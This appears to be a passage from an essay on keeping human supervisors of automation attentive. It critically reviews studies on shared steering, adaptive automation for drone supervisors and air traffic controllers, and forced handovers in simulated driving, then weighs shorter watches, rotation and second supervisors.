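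Car owners watched videos of highway driving and said what they would do. In one video, the car passed a pickup truck with a trailer whose wheels touched the lane line. Ford and Nissan owners were 40% less likely than the others to say they would keep their hands off the wheel, and 48% less likely when the truck had been weaving. They were also more likely to say they would steer to one side, by 26% and 29%.

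These are relative differences, so 48% could mean a fall from 50% of owners to 26%, or from 10% to about 5%. The answers are also only what people said they would do. Buyers may differ too, since someone who likes to steer might choose a car that allows it. On an empty road, both groups gave similar answers about their hands, which suggests that Ford and Nissan owners aren't just more cautious. But even there, they were 36% more likely to say they would steer, so they may enjoy steering more.

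Most owners believed that their system allowed shared steering, whether or not it did. If shared steering does influence drivers, it probably works through habit. Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, suggests that drivers become reluctant to intervene when they have to reactivate the system each time. Shared steering would also help with response checks, because a driver could turn the wheel to prove she is there without switching off the automation.

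### When the supervisor has too much to do

More manual work won't help someone who is already overloaded. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* describes the aim of adaptive automation as keeping a person's workload within a suitable range, so the software should do more when she is busy and less when she is not.

In *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009) studied busy supervisors. Participants supervised a drone and a ground robot in five-minute missions. They identified targets, rerouted the robot when it met an obstacle, answered radio messages and pressed a key whenever an icon moved on a map.

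In a preliminary experiment, 16 people noticed 35% of the moves that happened while they were working with the drone, but only 13% of those that happened when the robot stopped and its status bar flashed for help. The robot's problem may also have distracted them, not just the flashing, but the result suggests that an alert can make people miss changes elsewhere on a screen.

The main experiment had 16 new participants. In some missions, they did everything by hand. In others, software began identifying targets for them at the midpoint, either in every case or only if they had noticed fewer than half of the moves so far.

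| | By hand | Software in every case | Software only after poor performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves noticed after the midpoint | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Situation questions answered correctly after the midpoint | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload rating, out of 100 | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

The software clearly helped people notice more. Parasuraman and colleagues also credit the performance trigger with the further gain in the last column, which was significant for the moves and for workload but not for the questions. That is hard to accept, because people performed badly enough to trigger the software in 60 of 64 missions, so those in the last two columns almost always got the same help at the same moment. Even if people had noticed every move in the other four missions, the average would have risen by less than four percentage points, and the actual gain was 15. Chance or some unrecorded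 difference between the missions may explain most of it.

### Changing the automation when attention falls

Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues (2019), in *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation*, tested 14 professional Italian air traffic controllers on simulated traffic around Munich airport. Each worked two 45-minute scenarios. In one, software handled almost everything throughout. In the other, a system measured the controller's vigilance from brain signals (EEG) and reset the level of automation every five minutes, giving the controller more work if vigilance had mostly been low.

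Controllers spent 39% of the adaptive scenario with low vigilance, compared with 60% of the other scenario. Their vigilance score fell by 21% between the first and last five minutes of the adaptive scenario, compared with 50% in the other. They also looked at new aircraft slightly sooner in the adaptive scenario. Di Flumeri and colleagues didn't measure how well controllers did the job, so the experiment can't show that they would have caught more failures.

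The vigilance score is also a questionable measure of success. To calibrate it, the researchers recorded each controller during 15 minutes of automated traffic and trained the system to distinguish the first five minutes from the last five. The first five included two questions about the traffic. The score may therefore partly measure how busy controllers were, in which case giving them work would raise it whether or not it made them more vigilant. Four of the ten researchers worked for BrainSigns, a neurotechnology company, and had patented the classification method.

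The adaptive scenario also combined active work with monitoring checks. At the lower level of automation, controllers gave instructions and resolved conflicts by hand, while the system asked them questions about the situation and highlighted any aircraft they had neglected for too long. The experiment can't separate the effect of these checks from that of the work. It also didn't include a scenario in which the automation changed at random times, which the researchers recognise would be needed to show that the brain signals were useful.

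A driving experiment suggests that giving work back to people just as their attention lapses can be dangerous. Cabrall, Janssen and de Winter (2018), in *Adaptive automation*, had 31 people drive a simulated car at a constant 70 km/h. Six times per drive, they had to change a CD while looking at their hands. An eye tracker registered distraction when they looked away from the road for 1.5 seconds.

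In the backup condition, people steered and the software took over when they were distracted. In the forced condition, the software steered and gave control back to them when they were distracted. In the manual condition, they always steered.

| Median result | Manual | Backup | Forced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from lane centre | 0.54 m | 0.33 m | 0.18 m |
| Largest distance from lane centre | 2.49 m | 1.67 m | 3.14 m |
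| Workload, out of 100 | 46.7 | 31.7 | 46.7 |
| People who preferred it | 8 | 22 | 1 |

The forced condition had the best average because the software steered 76% of the time. But the lane was 5 metres wide, so a deviation of 3.14 metres put the middle of the car over the edge. The problem was partly technical, because the steering wheel could be off-centre when people took over, which made the car swerve. Even with the threat of losing the automation, people seem to have looked away from the road slightly more than when they drove manually.

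People looked away most in the backup condition, presumably because they trusted the software to take over. That was safe here because the software never failed. With software that can fail, backup steering would leave the supervisor inattentive just when the car depended on them.

None of these experiments included a group that received only an alert, so they can't show that changing the automation works better than a chime. They do show why the choice of signal matters more when the response is larger. A false chime takes up only a few seconds. But if a detector of inattention went off 80 times in an eight-hour shift, as in the earlier example, and each time gave the controller ten minutes of manual work, that work would add up to 800 minutes in a 480-minute shift. A designer would have to combine signals over several minutes, as Di Flumeri and colleagues did, which makes the system too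 slow to catch a brief lapse. A period of manual work therefore suits a controller whose attention has been fading for half an hour, but a driver who has just looked down needs a faster response, such as a chime.

### What active work costs

Every return to manual control involves a handover, and Hancock considers the harm from these handovers a serious obstacle to switching tasks back and forth over long periods. Planned handovers should do less harm than sudden ones because the supervisor can prepare for them while the software is still in control.

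The software may also do the work better than the controller does. Suppose it gives four wrong instructions in 1,000, and a controller who only watches misses 40% of them, so 1.6 errors get through. If she gives one instruction in nine herself, and the practice cuts her misses to 20% of the software's errors, about 0.7 of those get through. The total then falls only if she makes fewer than 8 mistakes per 1,000 of her own instructions, which is twice the software's error rate. With much better software, her manual work would add more errors than it prevented, unless the software checked her instructions.

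With some systems, it doesn't make sense for a person to do part of the work. A supervisor who flew one of 200 drones by hand would learn about that drone but leave the other 199 unattended. A Patriot missile operator who has 15 seconds to veto a launch can't work out the target's path herself. A developer who wrote part of a program herself would understand that part better, but she would lose some of the speed that is usually her reason for using an AI agent.

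Manual work gives people practice, an advantage that checks lack. A controller who guides some aircraft by hand each day rehearses what she will have to do when the software fails. This practice could justify periods of manual work even if they did not help her stay attentive.

### Shorter watches, rotation and a second supervisor

Employers can also reduce passive watching without changing the software. British rules let air traffic controllers work for up to two hours before they must have a break of at least 30 minutes. European Union rules normally limit airport screeners to about 20 minutes of continuous image viewing, then require at least ten minutes away from the images. The shorter limit fits the laboratory evidence better, because most of the decline in vigilance appears within the first 20 to 35 minutes.

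But shorter watches mean more handovers. A control position that changes hands every two hours has four handovers in eight hours, and one that changes every 20 minutes has 24. If each takes two minutes, handovers take up 48 minutes instead of 8, and the incoming controller starts each watch with an incomplete picture. Screeners avoid most of this problem because each bag is a separate case. Short watches therefore suit baggage screening better than air traffic control, where a conflict between aircraft may develop across a handover.

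What people do between watches also matters. In Helton and Russell's experiments, rest helped more reliably than a change of task, and the tasks most like the original tended to help least. A controller who rotates from one radar screen to another may get little relief.

A second supervisor could catch failures the first one misses. If each misses 20% of failures independently, only 4% get past both. Their misses will overlap more than that, because some failures are hard for anyone to see. If half of each person's misses are failures that nobody would notice, together they miss about 11%. They may also rely on each other to notice problems, and the Boeing 747 pilots who missed a quarter of their callouts did so with a colleague in the next seat.

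*The Sustained Attention Paradox* recommends sharing vigilance among several people but warns that they need to coordinate and maintain a shared understanding of the situation. Giving them different jobs might make them less likely to lose attention at the same time. One controller could guide some of the aircraft by hand while the other watched the software handle the rest, and they could swap every half-hour. Both would already know the traffic, so the handovers should be short.
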